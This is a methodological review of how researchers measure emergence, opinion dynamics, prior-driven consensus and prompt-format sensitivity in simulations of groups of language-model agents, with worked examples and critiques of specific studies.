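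Pooling can show that the 600 records, taken together, differ from their reshuffled copies, but not that a typical group does, or by how much. *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes, 2015) makes this point about brain imaging. The true amount of information can't be negative, so an average above zero may come from a minority of people, and the paper recommends estimating how common the effect is. A rough estimate is possible for the pair measure. If 32% of groups are significant, and 5% of unaffected groups would be significant by chance, then at least 28% of groups had a real effect, provided that the reshuffled copies are a fair comparison. The practical criterion gives no such minimum, because its 3.5% is below the 5% expected by chance.

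The condition on the reshuffled copies matters more as the number of groups grows. If the reshuffling removes something harmless, such as a habit of changing one's guess slowly, every group will score slightly above its copies, and with 600 groups the pooled p-value will be tiny. A weak effect in most groups could produce the same result, so a tiny pooled p-value isn't enough to rule out a weak flaw in the null model.

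### Feedback that everyone receives

All ten agents get the same message after every round. That alone can make the group signal predict itself better than its members do.

Imagine ten scripted agents that guess a little lower after "too high" and a little higher after "too low", each with a large random error of its own. The errors are so large that a single agent lands on the intended side only 58% of the time. In the total they partly cancel, so the group lands on the intended side 74% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed, the group signal provides 0.168 bits about its next value and each agent provides 0.0094, which gives

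S = 0.168 − 10 × 0.0094 ≈ 0.07 bits

None of these agents has a role or takes the others into account. The score depends on the size of the errors, and it becomes negative if the agents follow the feedback more closely. But 0.07 bits is also about the median corrected score that Riedl found in the 600 groups after removing time trends, so agents can produce an effect of that size without complementing one another.

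Riedl anticipated this kind of explanation and subtracted the behaviour of scripted groups that search for the target without coordinating. The corrected scores on the practical criterion stayed above zero. But the scripted agents made no random errors, so they all guessed the same number and had no such errors to cancel out. Scripted agents that made random errors would be a harder test.

The agents in this game affect one another, since each guess is part of the total that everyone hears about. To test whether this influence matters, a researcher could replay the feedback from one group's game to the agents of a second group. The second group would then receive realistic messages that none of its agents could influence. If they scored as high as before, the shared messages would be enough to explain the result.

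### Short records

When there are few observations, chance patterns look like information. In *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015), estimates of mutual information from 40 trials of a simulated system were positive on average, although the true value was zero. This bias affects synergy especially, because synergy is calculated by subtracting one estimate from another. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) reports that correcting for the bias reduced average synergy in an analysis of human brain recordings from 73.4 bits to 23.6 bits.

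A guessing game that lasts 20 rounds provides 19 steps from one round to the next. With two bins, the present and future of a pair of agents can combine in 16 ways. With three bins, they can combine in 81 ways, so most combinations never occur in the data. Riedl therefore used two bins, along with standard corrections, and then tried three bins as a check. These are the p-values for the pair measure with three bins.

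| What Riedl removed first | Plain | Persona | Theory of Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own time trend | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| The behaviour of scripted groups | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The same games support opposite conclusions about which prompts produce synergy. Riedl prefers the comparison with scripted groups because it is stricter, and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. That may be correct, but sparse data could equally explain the 0.025. When the analysis stopped at round ten, the practical criterion was again significant only under Theory of Mind (p = 0.028). The two results agree, but they come from the same 200 games and neither is strong.

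Short records bias the practical criterion's score downwards, because it subtracts the sum of ten inflated estimates from a single one. The corrected score removes this bias but has a different meaning. Rosas and colleagues proved that a raw score above zero implies emergence. A corrected score above zero means only that the real game scored higher than its reshuffled copies, and both may have negative raw scores. For example, the highest corrected score in the paper is 4.88, but the raw score S cannot exceed 1, because a signal in two bins contains at most 1 bit. The reshuffled copies of that game must therefore have had a median score of −3.88 or less.

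### Choosing what to measure

The result depends on the group signal, which the researcher must choose because the theory does not supply one. In the XOR case above, the score is 1 bit when the signal is the light. For the same two agents, it would be 0.07 bits if the signal were whether at least one switch was up. Riedl checked the main results with another signal, a weighted combination of the guesses. Riedl and Rosas say that the choice of parts, signal, delay and rule for redundancy all limit what a researcher can claim, and they ask researchers to try at least one alternative to each.

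Changing how the score treats shared information can reverse a finding. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of ten fish swimming together, using the centre of the school as the group signal. The fish were visibly schooling, but the average score was −0.01. The original formula had subtracted the information shared by all ten fish ten times instead of once. When the researchers added that information back, the score rose to 0.98.

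This correction works well for the identical agents, raising their score from −1 to 0. But it relies on the rule that counts the smallest amount of information any one member provides as shared by all of them. Riedl and Rosas warn that this rule can count information from unrelated sources as shared. The correction would raise the two strangers' score from 0.5 to 1, even though they share nothing. So it is hard to say how much of the 0.98 reflects schooling. Sas and colleagues found that a fuller version of the correction also changed which simulated flocks scored highest. The original score was highest for loose flocks that kept forming and breaking up, while the fully corrected score was highest for birds circling in a tight formation.

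Comparing prompts raises a similar difficulty, because groups whose guesses vary more have more information to divide up. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) uses null models to put systems that differ in this way on a common scale.

Even a correct measurement of synergy would not show what caused it. *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (2022) gives an example from physics that also applies to agents. Three agents each choose red or blue, and each wants to differ from the other two. They can't all succeed, so they end up in one of the six combinations with a two-to-one split. If these are equally likely, the total dependence among the three is 0.415 bits, but the three pairs account for only 0.245. The remainder looks like a property of the group as a whole, although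 each agent was only trying to differ from each of the other two. Synergy is therefore subject to equifinality too, as *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) points out.

### One game

All of Riedl's evidence comes from a single game, which the paper lists as a limitation. The game suits the method unusually well because agents can win only by making complementary guesses, and each agent's behaviour in a round is a single number. To apply the method to a simulated village, a researcher would first have to decide how to represent conversations as numbers.

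Other agents may not form stable roles even in this game. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) ran it on DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini models without giving them characters. When the feedback included the size of the error, no agent kept the same guess throughout a game. In human groups of ten or more, 19% of players did, which leaves the others fewer changing guesses to adjust to. Riedl's test for differences between agents is easier to pass, because an agent can count as different if it tends to guess higher than the others, even if it changes its guess every round.

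Riedl and Rosas now recommend that researchers state what their null model preserves and destroys, and that they first run the whole analysis on artificial cases with known answers, such as XOR. Gotelli and Ulrich gave ecologists much the same advice. For simulated agents, the artificial cases should include groups of strangers and groups of noisy scripts that follow shared feedback, because both can score above zero even when no agent adapts to another.

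## Can measuring influence between agents separate persuasion from shared bias?

A more direct approach than reshuffling the record of a finished run is to change what an agent's neighbour says and measure how much the agent's response changes. A researcher who knows how strongly agents respond to one another, and what the model would say unprompted, can predict where a discussion should end and compare that with the actual outcome. Yang (2026) tried this with five recent models in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*

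### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

The calculation rests on a model of opinion change that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each agent has an opinion on a numerical scale, here from 0 to 100, and updates it every round:

new opinion = γ × (neighbours' average) + (1 − γ) × (own starting opinion)

The number γ is the agent's susceptibility. An agent with γ = 0 keeps its starting value, and one with γ = 1 adopts its neighbours' average. Two agents that start at 20 and 80 settle at 40 and 60 if γ is 0.5, and at about 48 and 52 if γ is 0.9. The group's mean stays at 50 in both cases, because the mean doesn't change when all agents carry equal weight.

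Researchers often choose the value of γ themselves. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 agents with Friedkin-Johnsen agents whose γ is set to 0.5, which gives equal weight to their own convictions and to their neighbours. The paper attributes any difference to one group reasoning in language and the other averaging numbers, but the difference could also arise because 0.5 is the wrong value for Llama.

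Yang measures the value instead, by holding the agent's own opinion fixed, varying the neighbour's stated opinion, and fitting a line through the agent's updated opinions. The slope, called the *coupling gain*, was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. So if the neighbour says 80 instead of 20, DeepSeek's answer rises by about 26 points and Claude's by 9. Each figure comes from 20 repeats, which agreed closely, and rewording the prompt made little difference.

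In a control experiment, Yang replaced the neighbour's opinion with an impersonal number, and the agents moved about as far. DeepSeek's slope was 0.47 with the neighbour's opinion and 0.50 with the number, and Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09. The gain seems to measure how far a model shifts towards a figure in its prompt, whatever the source, which makes it harder to interpret as social influence. Agents that converge this way still affect one another, which is enough for Bedau's kind of emergence, but a sociologist could hardly call it persuasion.

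### The slope test

The Friedkin-Johnsen model has no place for biases that do not depend on the agents' starting opinions, as *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) points out. Yang adds one. Suppose the model prior is p, and it pulls every agent with weight q in each round, which leaves a weight of 1 − γ − q for the starting opinion. Once the discussion has settled, the group's mean m is the same from one round to the next, so

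m = γm + (1 − γ − q)m₀ + qp

where m₀ is the mean at the start. Solving for m gives

m = (1 − k)m₀ + kp, with k = q / (1 − γ)

The final mean is a weighted average of the starting mean and the prior, where k is the weight on the prior. To find k, a researcher runs the same discussion from several starting means and plots the final means against the starting means, which gives a line with slope 1 − k.

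Suppose the agents discuss what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, the model's own answer is 71, and k is 0.8. A group that starts with a mean of 15 ends at 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 71 = 59.8, and a group that starts at 90 ends at 74.8. The gap between the groups shrinks from 75 points to 15, a slope of 0.2, which shows the prior's influence. If the agents had only averaged their opinions, the groups would have ended at 15 and 90, a slope of 1. Someone who ran only the second group might have concluded that discussion brings people closer to the truth.

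Interaction can matter even when the slope is low. If the prior has a weight of only 0.08, then k is 0.08 when agents ignore each other but 0.8 when γ is 0.9. Agents that listen closely to each other keep less of their starting opinions, and their exchanges never cancel out the prior because it pulls them all in the same direction. Interaction can amplify a shared bias here, much as it did in the naming games.

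A slope of 1 is also ambiguous, because it appears even when nobody changes their mind. Researchers therefore have to check that the opinions moved closer together.

The number of rounds can also matter. Yang found that Claude and GPT-5.5 agents held on to their latest opinion rather than their first. In that case, the prior's effect accumulates over rounds, and the slope after T rounds is (1 − q)^T. With q = 0.1, the slope is 0.66 after four rounds and 0.12 after twenty, so the same agents could seem to be averaging in a short discussion and following their prior in a long one.

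### Debatable claims and settled facts

Yang ran the test on six claims with four of the models, five times in each case. On the four debatable claims, which were about remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, the slopes were close to 1 and the group's mean moved by at most 1.5 points. On the two settled claims, the average change from the starting mean was often much larger.

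| Claim | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

The equation fits Claude's flat-Earth result well. The slope was −0.07, so k is about 1, and the equation predicts that the group will end at the model's own answer. That answer was about 2 when Yang asked for it separately. The starting means averaged about 48, so the predicted change is about −46, and the measured change was −46.2.

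The size of a shift is a more reliable guide than the paper's label for it. Yang counts a result as an artefact of the prior if its 95% interval excludes zero, but describes DeepSeek as averaging on vaccines, where the interval is −6.5 ± 1.8. By the same rule, Claude's shifts of about one point on remote work and nuclear power would also be artefacts.

Flat-Earth agents end near 0, the bottom of the scale, so the limit on possible answers could distort the slope. To rule this out, Yang used three facts with answers further inside the scale: the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (71), of the human body made up of water (60), and of the air made up of oxygen (21). Qwen groups converged on the model's own figure from every starting point, with slopes of 0.00 or 0.01. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups did much the same for the Earth's surface and the air, but had slopes of 0.72 for the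 human body. Gemini's slopes were between 0.89 and 1.01. With three runs per condition, some of the intermediate slopes are quite uncertain.

Gemini presumably knows roughly how much of the Earth is covered in water, but it may simply have stuck to the opinion the prompt assigned it. This would count as averaging in the slope test, even though a group that was told to start at 15 and stays there may not have discussed anything.

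### Chuang and colleagues revisited

Yang presents these results as a re-analysis of an earlier study, *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), in which Chuang, Goyal and colleagues gave ten gpt-3.5-turbo agents different characters and starting opinions from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and reported its own opinion. There were 15 topics, each worded once as a true claim and once as a false one. The mean opinion started at zero and ended at −1.33 for false claims and +0.52 for true ones, so the agents had moved towards the truth.

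Yang objects that this result "conflates" averaging on debatable claims with the effect of the prior on settled facts, but the criticism goes too far. Chuang and colleagues used only topics with known answers, listed this as a limitation, and attributed the result to an "inherent bias" in the model. They also had agents report their opinions ten times without any interaction, and found a similar drift towards the truth. Yang's evidence comes from new runs on newer models, with numerical opinions in place of tweets, rather than a re-analysis of their data. Yang does add that the drift is absent on debatable claims and differs between models.

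The 2023 figures allow a rough version of the slope test. For global warming, Chuang and colleagues also started all ten agents at the same extreme. When the claim was that global warming is a hoax, the mean moved from +2 to −1.3, so k is about 0.8 if the model's own answer is −2. When the claim was that global warming is real, the mean moved from −2 to −1.2, so k is only 0.2 if the model's own answer is +2. These estimates come from very few runs, but they suggest that the prior's influence depends on how the claim is worded. Chuang and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to refute falsehoods more than to affirm truths.

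Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separate these influences more carefully. They had pairs of agents discuss 12 topics for five rounds, and worded each claim both positively and negatively. They modelled every change of opinion as the sum of four pulls: towards the partner, towards the model's own view of the topic, towards agreeing with any statement, and towards the first speaker's opening view. The model's own view explained more than any other single pull in all six models. The partner's pull tended to be stronger in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but these agents changed their opinions least, so this partly reflects weak biases.

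Brockers and colleagues also trained versions of the model Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change. The opinion that agents gravitated to shifted toward the views in those messages. This is good evidence that the pull comes from the model's weights, because changing the weights changed the pull.

### One neighbour or five

Yang next tried to predict which groups of six agents would reach agreement when discussing an issue in ordinary language. Before the discussions, Yang measured how far a group writing in ordinary language pulls a single agent, here called the group pull.

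| Model | Gain from one neighbour's number | Group pull | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The only groups that agreed were those of the two models with the lowest one-to-one gain, which moved least towards a neighbour's number. This is the reverse of the order the gain would predict. The switch from numbers to text explains part of this, since it lowered DeepSeek's gain with one neighbour from 0.43 to 0.27. But 0.27 is still far more than the pull of a whole group. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an agent that one neighbour can move must also respond to several neighbours who agree. Yang suggests that these agents do not simply add up their neighbours' influence, although the evidence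 across models is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.48 between the two measures in 15 models (p = 0.07).

Measuring group pull correctly identified the two models out of five whose groups would agree, but a random choice of two would do so one time in ten, so this is weak evidence on its own. Better evidence comes from 16 models, where a stronger group pull was associated with a smaller final spread (r = −0.70). That leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and agents on Mixtral 8x22B remained divided despite a strong group pull. Predicting agreement from group pull is also less ambitious, because measuring how a group moves an agent is already close to running the discussion. Researchers who want to predict how a simulated town will behave would need separate measurements for each kind of conversation in it.

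Yang also looked for agents that move away from a hostile neighbour, which could drive a group apart, and found none in the five models. When two opposed camps talked to each other, the gap between them shrank by about half. It stayed the same only when the prompt told agents to favour what they already believed. Chuang and colleagues likewise found lasting disagreement mainly after adding such an instruction. A report that agents polarised without one would therefore be surprising for this type of task, and the prompts would be the first thing to check.

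All of this evidence comes from one author, and most of it from groups of six to ten agents with three to five runs per condition. Yang has released the code and logs, so other researchers can repeat the work. The numerical scale is another weakness. According to *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), models distort opinions in different ways when they turn numbers into language and back. GPT models exaggerate in both directions, Claude exaggerates negative opinions, and Llama shifts everything downwards. Some of the differences between models in Yang's experiments may therefore reflect how they use a scale.

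### Agents that become surer than anyone was at the start

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, opinions can never leave the range in which they started, because every update is an average. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that opinions in discussions between language-model agents can leave that range. Three agents diagnosed a disease from its symptoms and passed their answers round a ring for five rounds. With Llama 3.1 70B, an agent's confidence in the correct disease rose more than ten points above the highest starting value in 77% of runs. In one run it went from 60% to 93%. Confidence passed the same threshold in 23% of runs with Qwen3 32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

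Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each agent has a hidden "anchor", a belief that its first answer doesn't fully express. For Llama, adding an anchor raised the share of changes explained in held-out runs from about 5% to 44%, but it did not help for the other two models. If hidden anchors exist, polling agents before a discussion would not fully reveal their prior beliefs. But the agents may also treat agreement as further evidence, as a doctor might when a colleague reaches the same diagnosis. None of the paper's analyses includes the obvious control, agents that reconsider their answers alone.

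*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that the Friedkin-Johnsen model fits most of its agents, with Mistral Large as the exception. But the prompt for this comparison invited agents to take their initial beliefs into account, so the prompt partly accounts for the fit.

### Opinions as magnets

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, had already measured how an agent responds to a whole group. Their agents chose between two meaningless options, the letters k and z. In each step, the program showed one agent a list of all the others with their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. Let m be the lead of the first option, meaning its share of the group minus the other option's share. For nearly all models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

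P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The same formula describes the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which every atom tends to line up with the average of all the others. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. When the group is split 60 to 40, an agent with β = 1 joins the larger side about 60% of the time and so roughly reproduces the split. With β = 3 it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows. Below 1, a majority fades away.

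Complete agreement takes a stronger pull, about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 3.5 for 1,000 agents. For most models, β also fell as the list of agents got longer, so each of these models had a critical size above which agreement would take impractically long. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers compare these sizes with the roughly 200 relationships a person can reportedly maintain.

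The limit may have more to do with how models read the prompt than with social behaviour. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement and found that GPT-4o's β stopped falling as groups grew once the prompt stated how many agents supported each option. But GPT-4o did equally well at every group size when the prompt only asked which opinion was more common. Itkin takes this as support for the reading explanation, though it suggests that the model can find the majority in a long list but fails to use it when choosing. Itkin's critical sizes are much larger (about 900 for GPT-4o), partly because they mark where β falls to 1 rather than where complete agreement becomes impractical.

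De Marzo and colleagues randomly swapped the two labels so that a preference for one would cancel out. This worked for the letters k and z but not for "yes" and "no", where the preference was too strong. The method is useful for studying coordination by itself, but most simulations involve options with meanings.

A follow-up paper, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), instead measures the bias, h, by replacing βm with β(m + h). With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent facing an even split picks the option it favours 69% of the time. If 95% of the group supports the other option, it picks its favourite only about 6% of the time. A large majority can therefore persist even when every member is biased towards the other option.

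The researchers fitted this formula to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, then tested its predictions in simulations. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on the former. When 45 of the 50 started with "biological sex classification", virtually all groups settled on that instead. Between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups chose renewable energy from every starting split. The gender result is strong evidence of interaction, because the model, prompt and options were the same and only the starting split differed. But the agents saw only a list of names and opinions and exchanged no arguments, so they were following a majority rather than being persuaded.

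The slope test would also give a misleading result for these groups. If a researcher started one group with a lead of 0.8 for the first opinion and another with a lead of 0.8 for the second, they would end at +1 and −1. The slope would be 1.25, which looks more like averaging than like a prior, even though the agents are biased and did not average. A third group that started evenly split would reveal the bias by ending at +1. Researchers therefore need to try several starting points, not just two, and include some near the middle.

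## Do the results survive small changes to the simulation?

Starting opinions are only one of many settings that a researcher chooses. Others, such as the layout of a persona or the length of an agent's memory, look so minor that researchers rarely vary them, but they can change the baseline. Suppose all twelve agents vote to close the main street after a discussion, and seven of them would have said yes in private. The discussion seems to have changed five votes. Now suppose the researcher rewrites the agents' descriptions as lists without changing their content. If all twelve still vote to close the street, but eleven would have said yes in private, the discussion seems to have changed only one vote.

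### One persona in three formats

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for effects of this kind in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents running on the same model play ten rounds, and in each round they choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers ran every condition 30 times and counted runs, not agents, as observations.

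Every agent was given the persona of a strategic player that maximises its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph of prose, a bullet list or a two-column table. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a bullet list than when it was prose. The same change made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2.

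*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from October, reports that GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with prose and 23.0% with the list. The published prompts differ slightly in wording as well as layout. The prose begins "You are a strategic participant", while the list contains only commands. The list and the table make a cleaner comparison, because they use the same phrases and the table only adds labels such as "Goal" and "Style". Cooperation still differs between them by 74 points for GPT-5.2 and 63 for Claude, so layout clearly affects these two models. For Gemini, the list and the table gave nearly the same result, so the wording may explain the gap between its prose and list results.

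Ye and colleagues call this a butterfly effect, which is a little misleading. In weather, the term means that nearly identical starting conditions lead to unpredictably different outcomes, but GPT-5.2 agents with the prose persona cooperated in almost every round of every run. Running the simulation more times with that format alone would only have made a researcher more confident in a result that depended on the format.

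Another version of the description used moral language, in which agents could "cooperate fairly" or "exploit" the other person. This raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 percentage points over the standard description, but had little or no clear effect on the other models. GPT-5.2's cooperation under the standard description must therefore have been 80.7% or lower, yet agents with the same prose persona had reached 98.2% in the persona experiment. The published prompts may explain this difference, which the experiment was not designed to measure. In the persona experiment, agents read that their opponent was another model with the same kind of prompt, whereas the standard description told them to maximise their total points.

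The format of an agent's memory mattered much less. Showing past rounds as a table or a story, with or without summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points. The largest gap for Gemini was 13.8 points, but it could have been due to chance.

### Playing a script and playing a copy

Single agents also played against four scripts: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random and one that copies the agent's last move. The table shows how much the persona's format changed cooperation, in percentage points, first on average against the scripts and then when two agents played each other.

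| Model | Prose or list, scripts | Prose or list, two agents | Prose or table, scripts | Prose or table, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction can therefore enlarge the effect of a format or almost remove it. Against the script that always cooperates, an agent earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so two formats can differ by at most 2 points per round. GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00 points more with the table than with the prose, so they almost always defected with the table and cooperated with the prose. When two of these agents played each other, they cooperated about equally often with either format.

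Retaliation could explain why some differences grow. Suppose two agents cooperate until one of them defects, and neither ever cooperates again. If each agent has a 1% chance of defecting unprovoked in each round, cooperation averages 91% over ten rounds. If the chance is 10%, cooperation averages 42%. A 9-point difference in each agent's chance of defecting therefore becomes a 49-point difference in average cooperation.

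This limits what a researcher can learn by testing prompts on one agent at a time. A researcher who tested GPT-5.2 this way would have worried about the table format, but the list format was the one that changed how pairs behaved.

### How unusual are these effects?

Many wording changes have much smaller effects. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (Williams and Hosseinichimeh, 2026) reports an epidemic simulation in which 100 agents decided every day whether to stay at home. Describing an agent as one that "is aware of" the virus rather than "knows about" it made no significant difference, and neither did changing the agents' names. But agents became more cautious when "knows" was replaced by "learns", perhaps because this makes the virus sound like news. With five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed small effects.

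De Marzo and colleagues tried five introductions to their majority-following experiment on three models. The curve was S-shaped in every case, but its fitted values changed. The general claim that agents follow majorities is therefore quite robust, but a prediction that a particular majority will persist despite the agents' bias may depend on the prompt. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), paraphrasing the instructions and personas changed simulated participants' scores by at most 13.3 points, less than switching between four agent designs did.

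Other results are more worrying because the direction of an effect can change as well as its size. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted drug-related behaviour for 224 profiles under two housing conditions. When the prompt was paraphrased, the predicted effect of housing kept its direction in 32% to 100% of profiles, depending on the model and the outcome. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of social norms, reports that sensitivity to the prompt varied between models without a consistent pattern across model families, so testing one model gives little indication of how sensitive another will be.

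### Who replies to whom

Ye and colleagues' other simulation was a social network of 100 agents that discussed whether to regulate advanced AI. Each agent had a short biography and a stance on a five-point scale. Over 15 rounds, active agents saw recent posts from their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. The stances could not change, so the simulation tests who talks to whom and cannot show persuasion.

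The main measure was *assortativity*, which is 0 if agents interact with their own side as often as chance predicts and 1 if they interact only with their own side. The researchers compared three starting networks in which neighbours held increasingly similar views, and found assortativity of 0.142, 0.247 and 0.287 respectively. Extending the agents' memory from two rounds to four made no significant difference.

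The effect of the starting network is partly built in, because agents could respond only to their neighbours. Even agents that replied to random posts in their feeds would interact more with their own side if most of their neighbours were on it. A baseline of such agents would show how much the language model added. The 30 runs in each condition appear to share one network, so they are good evidence that these three networks differ but weaker evidence about the effect of having similar neighbours in general. On the middle network, 54% of interactions were between agents on the same side. On four other networks with equally similar neighbours, the figure was between 69% and 76%. The researchers had built those four networks to vary which agents had the most connections, and in one of the networks they assigned these positions at random.

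Some findings changed in the follow-up. In the first paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised assortativity by 0.030, and making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the follow-up, the number of posts no longer mattered for GPT-5.2, while more frequent activity raised assortativity by 0.068. The researchers had also changed their statistical test, but this probably doesn't explain the new effect of activity, since the earlier test had detected an effect less than half as large. Memory length still made no clear difference for GPT-5.2, but a longer memory raised assortativity in the other three models.

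The follow-up also compared personas written as bullet lists and as prose in this simulation. With prose, assortativity in the GPT-5.2 network was 0.194 lower, a larger difference than between the two most different starting networks in the first paper. Here too, the layout wasn't the only change, because the list gave an agent's stance as a number and the prose gave it in words. Prose reduced the share of interactions between agents on the same side by about 5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 but increased it by 7 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

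Ye and colleagues traced the GPT-5.2 result to the agents' choice of whom to answer. Agents chose the same type of action under both formats 99.7% of the time, but the same target only 55.1% of the time. The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often agents would choose the same target in two runs with the same format, since the feeds in those runs also diverge.

### Which kinds of sensitivity discredit a claim?

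A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to one feature of a simulation to see whether the result survives. Ye and colleagues distinguish two types. A *design perturbation* changes what the researcher is simulating, for example who is connected to whom. A *representation perturbation* keeps the simulated situation the same and changes how the prompt presents it, for example as a list instead of prose. Shuffling the names in SILICA's naming game was a representation perturbation.

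Sensitivity to the design can be a useful finding when the design choice corresponds to something in human society. If echo chambers form only where neighbours already agree, the researcher has learned something about when they form and can narrow the claim. But the format of a persona prompt has no such counterpart, so if agents cooperate when their persona is written in prose but not when it is a bullet list, the result doesn't support a claim about why people cooperate.

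The two types alone do not fully determine which results are unreliable. Adding moral language, for example, is a change of presentation, but people also care whether someone calls an act exploitation. Ye and colleagues therefore ask whether the changed feature has a meaningful counterpart in human behaviour or social theory, which they call *context relevance*. A claim is limited if the result is sensitive to relevant features, and discredited if the result changes substantially with irrelevant ones.

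People can disagree about which changes should be irrelevant to a result. The researchers class memory length and the number of posts in a feed as irrelevant to their echo-chamber claim, but both could matter, since people forget and platforms choose how much to show. Whether a change is relevant also depends on what the simulation is for. Companies that deploy agents have to write their prompts in some format, so a safety tester would treat a 75-point drop in cooperation after a format change as an important finding about those agents.

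TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations) lists what a researcher might vary, with eight design dimensions and five representation dimensions.

| Type of change | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Design, individual agents | Model; persona content; beliefs and reasoning; memory |
| Design, interaction | Who can interact, when and how; interventions such as moderation |
| Design, whole system | Network, feed and rules; size and make-up of the population |
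| Representation | Format; order and placement of instructions; wording; presentation of past events; order of interactions |

### One claim on the audit card

Ye and colleagues add a five-step audit card. Here are its steps applied to the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably in the ten-round game.

1. **State the claim and what has to survive.** A researcher might require cooperation to stay above 80% in every format. (This cutoff is only an illustration.)
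2. **Classify the changes.** Persona format, game wording and memory format are all representation perturbations. Ye and colleagues consider only the game wording relevant to the claim.
3. **Register the test before seeing results.** The plan should name the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the cutoff. The researchers say that their own case studies were not preregistered audits.
4. **Report the size and uncertainty of each effect.** The largest changes were 75.2 points for persona format (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3), 19.3 for game wording and 6.2 for memory format.
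5. **Limit the conclusion.** The possible verdicts are robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive and inconclusive. This claim is implementation-sensitive, because an irrelevant change of format was enough to overturn it.

The choice of cutoff can affect the verdict. The first paper rated the echo-chamber claim "scope-limited" because the share of interactions within a side was below 50% on one starting network and above it on the others. But with three sides, chance alone should produce a share well below 50%. The network that fell below the cutoff, at 46%, still had positive assortativity, so its agents favoured their own side too. The follow-up changed the verdict to "inconclusive" because nobody had specified what counts as an echo chamber.

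### Objections to auditing

Ye and colleagues accept the objection that every empirical method is sensitive to the researcher's choices, but reply that other fields have developed routines for dealing with this. Social scientists, for example, use multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis under many reasonable sets of choices. This is a good reply, especially since prompts are so easy to rewrite. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that the many choices involved in simulating human answers can strongly affect the results, and cites earlier evidence that undisclosed flexibility produces false positives.

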